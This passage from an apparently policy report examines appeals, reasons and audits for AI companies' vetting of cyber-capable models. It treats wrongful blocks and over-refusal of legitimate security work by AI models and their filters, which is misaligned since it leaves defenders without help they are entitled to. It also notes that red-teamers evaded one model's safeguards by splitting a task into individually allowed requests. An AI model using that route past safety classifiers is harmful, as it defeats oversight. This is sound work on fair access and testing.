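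That method estimates how many flaws are left, but not how many are left because access is restricted. A company with limited places could find out by choosing at random among equally qualified applicants. Suppose 400 researchers qualify for 200 places, and after six months those with access have found an average of five flaws each that were later fixed, compared with four for those still waiting. The wait would have meant up to 200 fewer fixes, with a smaller loss if several researchers with access had reported the same flaws. The comparison would already allow for substitutes, because researchers on the waiting list could use open-weight models.

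## Giving reasons and hearing appeals

However carefully a company sets its rules and filters, it will turn away some honest people. Many of them could correct the mistake if the company told them what it was and someone there could change the decision. For example, an applicant whose certificate carries her maiden name would only have to send one more document.

People may want to contest a blocked request, a rejected application, or the withdrawal of access. A block usually delays work by only minutes but may happen again the next day. A rejection keeps someone out from the start, and a withdrawal can stop work halfway through a promised repair.

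### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked request | Approved users can submit a false-positive form | Users can report the block to Support |
| Rejected application | New application after seven days | Another attempt only if the verification page offers one |
| Withdrawn tier | At Anthropic's sole discretion if it sees a policy violation; no separate appeal listed | New application if the user's plan or security settings caused the loss; otherwise the notice's instructions apply |
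| Banned account | Appeal form | Appeal link or form |

Neither company sets a deadline for answering an appeal.

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes a red teamer's request that Anthropic blocked in April 2026. The block message cited the usage policy and "violative cyber content" and linked to the vetting form. He therefore knew the general category of the problem and could apply for an exemption, but the message did not offer a review of the block itself.

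Approved users have a better way to appeal. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September email to a new member, asks blocked users to check that they are signed in to the approved organisation and that their task isn't prohibited for everyone. If they are still blocked, they can submit a form, and staff will review the specific block.

OpenAI asks users who report a block to briefly describe the task. It tells them not to send exploit targets or confidential data about third parties unless it asks for them. This protects clients, but the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the user had permission to test the target.

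People who use a model through another company's product may have nobody to complain to. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the code editor Cursor's forum, a developer of security apps wrote that most of his prompts to Claude were blocked. Anthropic told him to apply through Cursor, but he found no way to do so. Cursor's staff replied that they were working on it and would offer it to enterprise teams first. Anthropic now tells such users to ask their platform for an enrolment link, which only helps if the platform has one.

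#### Rejected applications

An applicant Anthropic rejects keeps any lower tier the company has approved and can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Applicants can't edit or cancel a submitted application, so someone who includes a wrong link may have to wait for the rejection and then another week to correct it.

OpenAI has softened its position slightly. In the summer, its support staff told the rejected researcher in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* that verification did "not support retries or appeals". The current help page allows another attempt if the verification page offers one, but support staff still can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it.

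Reapplying is a poor substitute for an appeal. An applicant who doesn't know why she was rejected can only guess what to change, and if the company misread a good document, submitting it to the same system again may produce the same result.

#### Withdrawn access and banned accounts

OpenAI sometimes gives a clear reason for withdrawing access. The user in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* learned by email in July that he had lost his approval only because his paid plan no longer qualified. He bought an eligible plan and tried to verify again, but the page kept asking him to retry. The email had told him to contact Support if he suspected an error, but Support said it couldn't override the result.

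A ban on the whole account is more serious because it can also cut the user off from saved work. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, banned users can appeal through a form and export their data, sometimes with restrictions. Members of a paused organisation can request a review, and users can contest warnings by email. Anthropic says its replies are slower than usual. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) states that the company "may notify you with details and reasons", which leaves it free to give none, and that it reverses its action if an appeal succeeds.

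#### Whether anyone outside reviews the decision

Neither company's vetting rules mention an independent reviewer, or an emergency route for people responding to an attack.

Applicants have two outside routes, but neither fits these disputes well. OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions* allows either side to start arbitration if they haven't settled a complaint within 60 days. The arbitrator is independent of the company but is likely to ask whether OpenAI broke its contract, and OpenAI doesn't promise access to Daybreak to any applicant, even one who has paid for a commercial agreement. The other route, the European Union's Digital Services Act, gives users of online platforms a right to complain, but it covers only parts of what AI companies do.

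### Whether reasons help attackers

The main objection to giving detailed reasons is that attackers can use them too. A thief who learns that his request scored just above the filter's threshold can reword it until it passes. A rejected impostor who learns that his company's web address was too new can buy an older one. If the AI provider reveals that it linked two of his accounts through the same payment card, he will use different cards next time.

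Withholding the reason for a rejection also does harm, and it may harm honest applicants more than attackers. Suppose there are eight possible grounds for rejection, and an applicant who failed on one of them corrects one thing each time she reapplies. Without a reason, she needs 4.5 new applications on average. At one a week, that takes more than a month, compared with one week if the company had told her the ground. An attacker with eight stolen identities can test all eight corrections in one week.

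Some reasons are also useless to an attacker. For example, the rule that the name on a certificate must match the applicant's is already public, so telling an applicant that he broke it reveals nothing, and he still has to obtain a matching certificate. A company can safely give a reason if the rule is public, or if knowing the rule doesn't make it easier to satisfy dishonestly. It should keep a reason secret if the rule works only because attackers don't know about it.

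| What went wrong | What the company can tell the user | What it should keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or expired document | Which document, and what would replace it | Nothing |
| Names that don't match | Which two documents differ | Nothing |
| Unsupported country or plan | The rule and the user's recorded country or plan | Nothing |
| Suspected forgery | That it couldn't accept the document, and another way to prove the same fact | The flaw that revealed the forgery |
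| Requests outside the approved work | The dates, the type of activity and the rule | The classifier's score and threshold |
| Links to a known attacker | That it suspects misuse, and how to appeal | The signals that connected the accounts |

#### What a bank may tell its customer

US banks face a stricter version of this problem. A bank must not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious-activity report, because a launderer who knew could move the money or destroy evidence. Many banks seem to have treated this rule as a reason to give customers no explanation at all.

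In September 2026, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and four banking regulators corrected that reading in their *Joint Statement on SAR Confidentiality* (2026), which followed complaints from people asking how banks could communicate openly during a fraud investigation. The secrecy covers the report and anything that would reveal it. Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026) explains that a bank may still discuss the underlying facts, including dates, amounts and the parties to a payment, and may tell a customer that it intends to close an account over suspected fraud. Tyfone notes that a bank may also ask where money came from, which gives an honest customer a chance to explain before the account is closed.

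AI companies could draw the same line. Users already know what they asked the model, so telling them which requests were flagged reveals little about how the company detected them. A complete list carries some risk because it would show an attacker which requests had gone undetected, but a few examples would be enough for an honest user to respond.

The US statement allows banks to explain account closures but doesn't require them to. Pratt (2026) argues for such a requirement in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*. AI companies are in the same position as banks before the statement, except that no secrecy law has ever stopped AI companies from explaining their decisions.

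### How appeals have worked elsewhere

#### UK bank accounts

For accounts opened from 28 April 2026, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) requires UK banks to give customers 90 days' notice before closing an account, up from two months. In the notice, the bank must explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them. It must also explain how to complain to the bank and, where the customer has the right, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a public body that settles disputes between financial firms and their customers.

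The exceptions are wide. A bank doesn't have to give notice if it can't complete its identity checks or has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used the account for serious crime. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) records that an earlier draft required a reasonable belief, and that ministers lowered the standard after the industry called it too hard to meet. O'Donnell's *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down* (2026) reports that banks gave financial crime as the main reason for most closures. If banks can show grounds for suspicion in most of those cases, the exceptions could cover most of the people the rules were meant to protect.

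Another, more carefully limited exception lets the bank skip the 90 days if a customer abuses the staff or lied when opening the account, but the bank must still send its reasons without delay. An AI company that suspects misuse could similarly cut off access at once while still giving an explanation and a chance to appeal.

The government estimated the cost to the industry at £76.1 million over ten years. At 2025's rate of about 453,000 closures a year, that is roughly £17 per closure. The cost per customer who benefits will be higher, because the new rules don't cover older accounts or the exceptions.

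The ombudsman's figures predate the change. It received 3,858 complaints linked to account closures in the 2023/24 financial year, 44% more than a year earlier, according to City AM's *Business 'debanking' complaints nearly double in a year*. Data published by the House of Commons Treasury Committee show that the ombudsman upheld 36% of closure complaints that year, compared with 27% or less in each of the previous three. Complaints from businesses rose from 367 to 666. FIN.'s *Debanking complaints spike* reports that complaints about closures involving financial-crime concerns or political figures trebled.

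An outside reviewer therefore found fault in more than a third of the cases, even though the banks had already had a chance to correct them. Some of those faults probably concerned poor notice rather than the closure itself. O'Donnell reports about 408,000 account closures in the 2023–24 tax year, though a quotation in the same article gives that number for a later year. In either case, only about one closure in a hundred led to a complaint to the ombudsman.

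#### The UN sanctions list

The United Nations keeps a list of people and organisations linked to Islamic State and al-Qaida. Member states must freeze the assets of everyone on the list and ban the individuals from travelling. In the list's early years, those on it had no independent body to appeal to and often didn't know the evidence against them. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the list, challenged the European Union's freeze of his assets. In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the EU had violated his rights, partly because nobody had told him the evidence against him.

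The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson the following year. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments for about four months, then spends about two months in dialogue with the petitioner, usually including an interview, and writes a report with a recommendation. Some governments let the Ombudsperson read classified material that the petitioner can't see. This partly solves the problem of secret evidence, because someone independent can test the evidence without making it public.

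Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 members of the sanctions committee agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. Before that, a single member could keep someone on the list by objecting. By the early 2020s, the office had completed roughly 90 cases, about 70% of which had ended in removal.

An AI company could use the same two methods. A reviewer could read the classifier's scores and the fraud team's notes without passing them on, and the reviewer's recommendation could take effect automatically unless someone senior overruled it. But the UN's timetable of half a year or more would be too slow for a researcher with a disclosure deadline. Ombudspersons have also complained that their consultant contracts gave them too little independence from the institution whose decisions they reviewed.

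#### Online platforms in the European Union

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain most decisions to remove content or suspend an account. Users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't rely on software alone to decide the complaint. A user who is still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body certified by national regulators. The body's decisions aren't binding, but the platform must take part in good faith and usually pays the fees.

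The European Commission reported that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The disputes were a tiny and unusual selection of the many millions of moderation decisions the platforms made in those months.

A researcher probably couldn't use this route to challenge restrictions on a model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and several other services, and says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions". It doesn't list OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, or its API, and security workers rely on both. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the law. A banned ChatGPT user in the EU might have a case,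 but the law was written for decisions about what people post, so it is hard to apply to a rejected application for a less restricted model.

### What a reversal rate can show

Dispute bodies reversed the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, but this figure doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong overall, because people choose whether to appeal. Those with a good case may be much more likely to appeal, or less likely if they have work to do and can switch to another model.

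Suppose two companies each ban 10,000 accounts, and their reviewers never make a mistake on appeal.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bans | 100 | 5,000 |
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 50 | 100 |
| Correctly banned users who appeal | 50 | 100 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 50% | 50% |

Company A and Company B publish the same reversal rate, even though 1% of Company A's bans were wrong and 50% of Company B's were. At Company B, 4,900 wrongly banned people never appealed.

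Anthropic's published figures leave the share of mistaken bans very uncertain. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. About 3.5% of banned users appealed, and 10.6% of those appeals succeeded. If reviewers caught every mistake among the appealed bans and all other bans were correct, 0.4% of bans were wrong. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million accounts were banned by mistake. These figures cover bans of every kind, including those for using Claude from an unsupported country, and Anthropic doesn't publish separate figures for cyber work.

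The trend is just as hard to interpret. In the previous six months, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the same period, a success rate of 3.3%. The success rate then tripled while the number of bans grew almost eightfold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become better at spotting them. To find out, someone would have to check a random sample of unappealed bans.

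### The proposal for a safe harbour

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed protection for people who test AI models in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. To find dangerous behaviour in a model, researchers often have to break its terms of use by trying to make it do forbidden things. The company can then suspend their accounts or sue them, and Longpre and colleagues argued that fear of this discourages independent research. More than 300 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

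In the legal part of the proposal, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow normal rules for reporting flaws. The technical part protects their accounts. Universities or other trusted organisations could decide who counts as a researcher, so that the company doesn't choose its own critics. Researchers would also be able to appeal a suspension through a transparent process with independent review.

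This proposal covered research on AI models, so it wouldn't automatically protect a researcher who uses a model to look for flaws in a hotel's website. The legal promise would help her even less, because the hotel could still sue. But the review of suspensions would work the same way for both kinds of research, because the reviewer has to decide whether someone whose actions looked like an attack had a legitimate purpose and stayed within agreed limits.

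Companies have adopted more of the legal part than the technical part. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing promise to security researchers so that it also covered research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. In August 2024, Anthropic opened a bounty programme that paid invited researchers to look for ways around its safeguards, giving them explicit permission for work that might otherwise get them banned. In January 2026, the bug bounty company HackerOne published a standard safe-harbour text for AI research that other companies can adopt.

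Independent review of suspensions has made much less progress, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers it under its current ban rules. A company gives up little by promising not to sue researchers, since it would rarely want to anyway, but letting an outsider restore an account means giving up some control. The company will also take the blame if that account is later used in an attack. Independent review needs to address this concern, for example by letting a senior manager overrule the reviewer in writing.

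### A workable procedure

The procedure below is for people who have verified their identity or have tried to and failed. Offering it to everyone would be too expensive. Anthropic received about 66,000 appeals a month in the first half of 2026, and spending half an hour on each would take more than 200 full-time staff. If 1,000 of those monthly appeals concerned vetted cyber access, three or four people could handle them.

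| Decision | First answer from a person | Access in the meantime | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked request | One working day | Everything except the blocked task | Only if the same task is blocked repeatedly |
| Rejected application | Five working days | Any lower tier the applicant qualifies for | Within 14 days |
| Withdrawn tier or banned account | Two working days | Defensive work on systems the user has shown to be hers | Within 14 days |
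| Emergency request | One hour | Analysis of logs and malware for 72 hours | After the emergency |

The company sends a notice as soon as it acts. The notice says whether a filter, the model or a member of staff made the decision, gives a reason from the safe list, and explains what the user can still do and how to appeal. The company also sends it to a second contact the user registered in advance, in case a thief controls the account.

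Someone who took no part in the first decision then reviews it and can change it. The reviewer can ask a question before deciding, since many cases depend on a single fact, such as whether a server's owner had agreed to a test. If the company misses its deadline, an applicant gets the lowest tier until the company answers. For a withdrawal, the case goes straight to the outside reviewer.

Continued access during an appeal is the most dangerous part of the process, because an attacker could appeal simply to gain two more days. The company should cut off all access if it has evidence that someone stole the account, that the user lied about who they are, or that an attack is under way. In other cases, it can limit the user to tasks that would help an attacker very little.

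Several AI companies could pay for a shared panel of outside reviewers. Its members might come from universities, bug bounty platforms and national cyber agencies, and would serve fixed terms so that no company could remove them for a decision it disliked. They would see the secret evidence under a confidentiality agreement. Their decision would take effect after three days unless a named executive overruled it and gave the panel written reasons. The company would keep the final say, but it would have to overrule the panel openly and could be asked how often it had done so.

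#### Emergency access

A two-day answer is too slow for someone whose network is under attack, as Hugging Face found when it couldn't get hosted models to analyse its logs. An emergency route has to be quick without becoming the easiest way for an impostor to gain access.

Preparation makes this much easier. A clinic could register for free before any attack by naming two people, a phone number and the internet addresses it controls. It wouldn't need to install a model or train anyone. During an attack, one of those people would call a line staffed day and night, and the staff would call back on the registered number. If a clinic hasn't registered, a national cyber agency or a response firm that the company already knows could vouch for it.

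The company then opens access for 72 hours to the tasks a responder needs most, such as reading logs, decoding malicious scripts and checking whether an intruder is still present. It doesn't allow the development of new exploits, so a false caller gains little. If one call in 20 were false, and each false caller did $20,000 more damage than he could have with an open-weight model, the average cost would be $1,000 per call. A hospital that understands an attack several hours sooner would probably save far more.

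Lifting the filter doesn't remove the refusals trained into a model, so the emergency route has to connect users to a model that will accept real attack code as evidence. The company also has to mark the session so that its malicious material doesn't count against the account later. After the emergency, staff can review the whole session and close the account if the user's story was false.

### One case from start to finish

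A bug bounty hunter has access at the lowest vetted tier of a company that follows this procedure. One weekend she tests a hotel chain's booking site under a private programme whose rules forbid her from naming the client. The filter blocks 22 of her requests, and on Monday at nine an automatic rule revokes her vetted access.

The notice arrives within minutes. It says that an automatic rule made the decision and that requests on Saturday and Sunday seemed to attack a system she had no permission to test, and it includes three examples. She can still use the public model, and she keeps her vetted tier for a practice server she has shown to be hers.

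She can't send her contract, but the AI company has already seen the site's address in her requests. She asks the bounty platform to confirm that she was allowed to test that address on those dates, and it does so on Tuesday without adding anything about the client. On Wednesday morning a reviewer who had no part in the automatic rule restores her tier.

The reviewer upholds one block. The hunter had asked for a script that changed a guest's booking, and her tier allows her to confirm a flaw but not to develop an exploit. She objects that the hotel chain won't pay without proof that an outsider can alter a booking. The case goes to the outside panel, which reads the classifier's record and the programme's rules. Nine days later the panel recommends letting her alter a dummy booking she has made herself. The executive doesn't object, so the permission takes effect.

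She has lost two days of full access and waited almost two weeks for one script, which is still slow for a bounty hunter because a rival may report the flaw first. Under a rule that only let her reapply after seven days, she would have lost at least a week without learning which requests caused the problem.

A thief who had taken over her account would have had less success appealing, because the notice would also have gone to her second contact and the reviewer would have asked for a login with her registered security key before restoring access.

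### Appeals that exist only on paper

A company can publish an appeal form and still correct almost none of its mistakes, and the most obvious sign of this is a standard reply that could answer any case. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter who posts as tanwe says OpenAI banned him after he pasted in security job applicants' CVs that mentioned exploits and penetration testing. OpenAI rejected his appeal with a message saying it would consider no further requests. He had seen the same sentence in other users' unrelated cases and doubted that anyone had read his appeal.

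Replies that get the basic facts wrong are stronger evidence. The user in *Account Deactivated* had lost his account, but OpenAI's reply in July upheld a decision "to issue a warning". Someone who had opened the file would probably have noticed the mistake. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a developer says OpenAI banned him for scanning his own team's app and then finally rejected his appeal. If OpenAI had asked him to prove that he controlled the app's server, his answer could have settled the main question.

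These accounts are one-sided, and people whom OpenAI banned for good reason can also write convincing posts. But without knowing who was right, outsiders can check whether the company sets a deadline for answering appeals, whether the staff who answer can change the result, and whether it publishes separate figures on appeals and reversals for blocks, applications and withdrawals. OpenAI promises only to respond to appeals against deactivation "as promptly as possible".

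Another sign is that complaining in public can work better than appealing. After tanwe described his case on OpenAI's forum, a staff member opened a support ticket for him, even though the company had told him it would consider no further appeals. Researchers who have promised a client secrecy can't make their case in public.

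## Auditing the gate

An appeal can correct only a decision that someone contests. Most people who lose a few minutes to a wrong block never write to the company, and an applicant who gives up and downloads an open-weight model doesn't complain either. An auditor can start from all the company's decisions, including those nobody disputed.

This matters most for small errors that fall on many people. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 7,500 requests in a month, each from a different user, and each user loses ten minutes rewording the request. Together they lose 1,250 hours, but none has lost enough to bother appealing. Unequal treatment is also hard to see from a single case. A researcher in Kenya who waited three weeks for an answer could not know that applicants in Canada got theirs in two days.

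### The records an auditor needs

| Event | What the company should record |
|---|---|
| Block | Date, model, filter version, score and threshold, the user's tier, broad kind of task |
| Refusal | Date, model, the user's tier, broad kind of task, and how the company detected the refusal |
| Allowed request | The same details as for a block, for a small random sample |
| Application | Type of applicant, country, kinds of evidence supplied, dates of application and answer, decision and reason |
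| Withdrawal or appeal | Who or what decided, the reason, the dates and the result |
| Rule change | Old wording, new wording and date |

Refusals are the easiest of these to miss. A block is an event in the company's system, but a refusal is an ordinary reply that someone has to look for. The student competition study searched for set phrases, which overcounted refusals.

Anthropic may also delete the text of requests before anyone checks it. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, then deletes it unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires longer. An auditor who came once a year would find about eleven months of it gone. Anthropic could have reviewers judge a random sample every week, before the deadline, and keep only their verdicts. It has promised to use the retained data only for safety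 purposes, so it would have to make clear that checking for wrong blocks counts as a safety purpose.

### Running the same requests on every release

The cheapest way to audit the gate is to test it with a fixed set of legitimate requests. Defenders contribute real tasks, with names and passwords removed, and experts agree on which tier should be able to complete each one. For every new model or filter, the company runs the tasks through the complete system, with the settings a real user would have. It repeats each task several times because a model's answers vary. Staff record whether each attempt ended in a useful answer, a refusal, a block or a switch to a weaker model, and compare the results with those for the previous release.

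Such a comparison can reveal an increase in wrongful refusals that tests of malicious requests alone would miss. Anthropic reported that, on cyber test cases in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also wrongly refused more requests.

The set can include pairs of requests that differ in one detail, such as the request Linder and colleagues sent with and without a malicious introduction. Campbell and colleagues suggest also measuring how refusals affect the work itself, and whether a model properly accounts for a user's authorisation.

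For Fable 5.1, Anthropic built a test of this kind by sampling cyber-related traffic from two older Opus models, using a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and comparing how often different models' safeguards blocked them. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. Real sessions are better evidence than invented questions, but the language model sorted them according to Anthropic's policy, so it probably would not have counted a bounty hunter's authorised exploit as defensive.

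A fixed set of test tasks can't show how often people send each kind of request. Developers can also adjust a filter until it passes the set without improving it elsewhere, so the auditor should keep some tasks secret and replace others each year. A small change in the failure rate could also be chance. On 400 tasks, a rise from 10% to 12% is only eight more failures.

### Reviewing a random sample of blocks

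To learn how often the filter stops real users by mistake, an auditor draws a random sample of all blocks from a given period, whether or not the user complained. Two security experts read each block with enough of the conversation to understand the task, but without the classifier's score, which might sway them. They judge it separately against written criteria, and a third expert settles any disagreement. Linder and colleagues' five ratings could serve as the criteria, since they are meant for auditing refusal policies as well as designing them. If each expert takes 15 minutes per block, 400 blocks take the two experts 200 hours combined, plus the time to settle disagreements.

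Suppose a company receives a million requests in a month, almost all of them legitimate, and blocks 10,000. The experts review 400 of the blocks and find that 300 stopped legitimate requests, so an estimated 75% of blocks were wrong. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400), or about 4 percentage points, which puts the true share between roughly 71% and 79%.

If 75% of all 10,000 blocks were wrong, the filter stopped about 7,500 legitimate requests, or about 0.75% of the nearly one million legitimate requests. Both percentages count the same mistakes, but the first divides them by all blocks and the second by all legitimate requests. A blocked request therefore has a 75% chance of having been legitimate, while a typical legitimate request has a 0.75% chance of being blocked. A company could truthfully advertise the 0.75% figure even if its critics were also right to quote 75%.

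Neither percentage measures how much legitimate security work the filter blocks. Suppose 20,000 of the million requests were legitimate security work, and 6,000 of the wrong blocks fell on them. The filter then wrongly blocked 30% of that work and about 0.15% of the other requests. To calculate these rates, the auditor also needs the sample of allowed requests to estimate how much security work got through.

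The result also depends on what counts as a false positive. Of the 300 legitimate requests in the example, the company perhaps blocked 60 by mistake and the other 240 on purpose, because they fell in its safety margin or in a restricted dual-use category. If the company counts only unintended blocks, as Anthropic does, 15% of the 400 blocks were false positives. Users would count all 300, or 75%. The auditor should publish both figures, because a better classifier would fix the errors but only a change of policy would release the other 240 requests.

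Experts often can't tell from the text whether a sender had permission. If they couldn't decide 40 of the 400 cases, the estimate would be uncertain by ten points, more than the 4-point margin of sampling error. That margin also holds only if the blocks are unrelated. If many come from the same few long sessions, the real margin is wider.

Reading blocked requests doesn't reveal attacks the filter missed, and reading random allowed requests is a poor way to find them. If reviewers read 1,000 allowed requests and found no attacks, there could still be almost 3,000 attacks among the 990,000 requests that got through. Companies therefore pay testers to attack the filter. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaches, according to Anthropic. In ten of the 11, the testers split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows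 individually, so a reviewer reading them separately might have called them all harmless.

### Sending matched applications

Economists test for discrimination in hiring by sending employers pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. An auditor could test a vetting programme in the same way:

1. Choose one trait to test, such as the applicant's country.
2. Write pairs of applications with equivalent experience, evidence and planned work, changing only that trait.
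3. Vary the wording and send the two applications on different days, in random order, so that the staff don't recognise the pair.
4. Record each decision, how long it took and whether the company asked for more evidence.

The identity check makes this audit harder than one that sends out made-up CVs, because an auditor can't lawfully invent passports. The company would have to mark the test identities as verified without telling the staff who judge the applications. Real volunteers could apply instead, but no two of them would have exactly the same record.

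A difference between two small groups can easily be chance. Suppose the company really approves 80% of one group and 60% of the other. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, which they call the significance level. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which they call the power of the test. The number of applicants needed in each group is then about

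(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78,

or roughly 80. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If the rates were 80% and 70%, the auditor would need about 290 applicants per group. These numbers are for unrelated applicants, and well-matched pairs may need somewhat fewer. A test with 20 applicants per group would usually miss even the 20-point gap, so a company shouldn't cite such a test as proof of equal treatment.

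Matched applications can't measure the effect of the evidence requirements, because both applicants in a pair supply the same evidence. They also provide no information about people who never apply.

### Comparing approval rates and waiting times

The company's own records cover far more applicants than any test could. An auditor can group them by type of applicant and country, calculate the approval rate and waiting time for each group, and then check whether any gap remains among applicants with similar evidence. In this invented example, it disappears:

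| | Organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a public security credential | 75% | 25% |
| Approved, with a credential | 90% | 90% |
| Approved, without one | 50% | 50% |
| Approved overall | 80% | 60% |

The staff treat organisations and individuals identically when they submit the same evidence, so a test with matched applications would show no difference in approval rates. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the credential, which fewer individuals have. Whether that is fair depends on how well a credential predicts honest use. The company could check this by comparing how often it removes approved users for misuse among those who have a credential and those who don't.

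Average waiting times can mislead because they leave out applications that are still open at the time of the audit. If the company answers 60 of 100 individual applicants within two days and leaves the other 40 waiting for a month, the average wait for answered applications is at most two days. The auditor should report how many applicants had an answer after two days, a week and a month, and count open cases as unanswered.

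Comparisons are unreliable for countries with only a handful of applicants, and comparing many countries produces false alarms. Even if the company treated 20 countries identically, 20 separate tests at the 5% level would have about a 64% chance of showing at least one statistically significant difference. An auditor who finds a difference should check whether it reappears in the next quarter's applications before accusing anyone.

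### What bank examiners look for

For decades, bank examiners have checked how banks screen customers, but they look much harder for missed criminals than for honest customers wrongly turned away. The evidence is mostly indirect and comes from how banks behave, such as filing needless suspicious-activity reports to avoid criticism. In GAO's survey, an estimated 74% of banks outside the Mexican border region (margin of error 60% to 85%) cited heightened oversight as a reason for limiting or refusing accounts. Banks would have less reason to behave this way if examiners criticised needless refusals as readily as missed launderers.

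In a 2015 speech that GAO quotes, Nathan Sheets, a senior Treasury official, described a gap between the standards supervisors said they applied and the standards banks thought they had to meet. Banks said they closed accounts more because managing the risk had become too expensive than because they couldn't manage it, and they were unsure what supervisors would accept.

In December 2019, GAO concluded that bank examiners needed more information on how to assess banks' controls for money transmitters, a category that includes remittance firms. *Regulators should improve AML exam procedures related to money transmitters* (regreport.info, 2019) reports that GAO asked four regulators to improve examiners' ability to judge these controls through better procedures, training or both. If a bank doubts that its examiner can recognise good controls, it has another reason to close a money transmitter's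 account.

#### Missing data on closures

GAO's work on the border shows how much an audit depends on routine records. A federal database lists every bank branch as of 30 June each year, so GAO could establish that Calexico, California, lost five of its six branches between 2013 and 2016, and could test which kinds of county were losing branches nationwide. To learn about closed accounts, GAO had to survey banks. It estimated that 80% of border banks (plus or minus 11 percentage points) had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk.

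That survey could not show how many of the customers were honest. GAO relied on discussion groups for the customers' side, and members described banks dropping long-standing customers, sometimes without notice or explanation. A produce trader said she needed almost seven months to open a new account. A closure can do serious harm, as her case shows, but discussion groups can't measure how common such harm is.

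The regulators had reviewed parts of their money-laundering rules without examining whether the rules led banks to drop customers. GAO concluded that the regulators and Congress "do not have the information needed" to tell whether the rules could work better or be less burdensome. In testimony that year, GAO said it had recommended that Treasury assess how far remittances were shifting away from banks. Treasury provided no comments on the recommendation.

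Later reforms changed bank examinations more than the data on account closures. A joint statement in July 2019 stressed that scrutiny of a bank should depend on its risk, but the steps GAO lists as carrying out its main recommendation do not include a count of closed accounts. The August 2025 executive order on fair banking made some wrongful closures a matter for supervisors, but it would not normally cover a remittance firm that loses its account because the firm is expensive to monitor.

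#### The same imbalance in AI

Outside tests of AI companies' gates have a similar bias. The testers Anthropic hired for Fable 5.1 tried to break its safeguards, and Trajectory Labs alone spent about 74 hours on this. Anthropic itself measured how often the safeguards blocked legitimate requests. If outsiders report only the attacks that get through, the company can satisfy them by blocking more, and no independent party will measure how much legitimate defensive work is blocked as a result.

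### Who should do the audit

The AI company has the records and knows how its systems work, so it can run checks every week. But it also wrote the rules, and a high rate of wrong blocks would embarrass it. It could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning the audits to staff who don't build the filter and who report directly to the board. Those staff would probably still use the company's narrow definition of a false positive.

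A hired firm can bring security expertise and sign a confidentiality agreement. But it wants the company to hire it again, and the company usually decides what it may see. In Persona's code review, for example, the reviewers saw no customer data, so they couldn't say whom OpenAI had screened. A fixed contract of several years would make the firm less afraid of losing the work. The firm should also have the right to publish what it asked for and what the company refused to provide.

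A government institute such as the UK's AISI doesn't depend on the company's fees and already tests these models. But ministers will blame it for a missed attack more readily than for a frustrated researcher, a pressure bank examiners also face. Some users would also object to a state body reading the unpublished flaws they have found, since governments use such flaws for spying. An institute could avoid much of this objection by running a fixed set of legitimate tasks, which involves no one's private work.

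Academics can publish unwelcome results and are well placed to design an audit's statistics. But many depend on AI companies for access, computing credits or research funding, and some will have applied to the programme they are auditing. Industry research has its own conflicts of interest. Campbell and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, and most of Linder and colleagues work at Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models.

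Dividing the work would make each party's conflict of interest less damaging. The company could keep the records, academics could choose the samples and publish the method in advance, and a hired firm could then judge the blocks. None of them could easily change the result alone. A government institute could also check a small part of the work each year.

### Protecting private work in the logs

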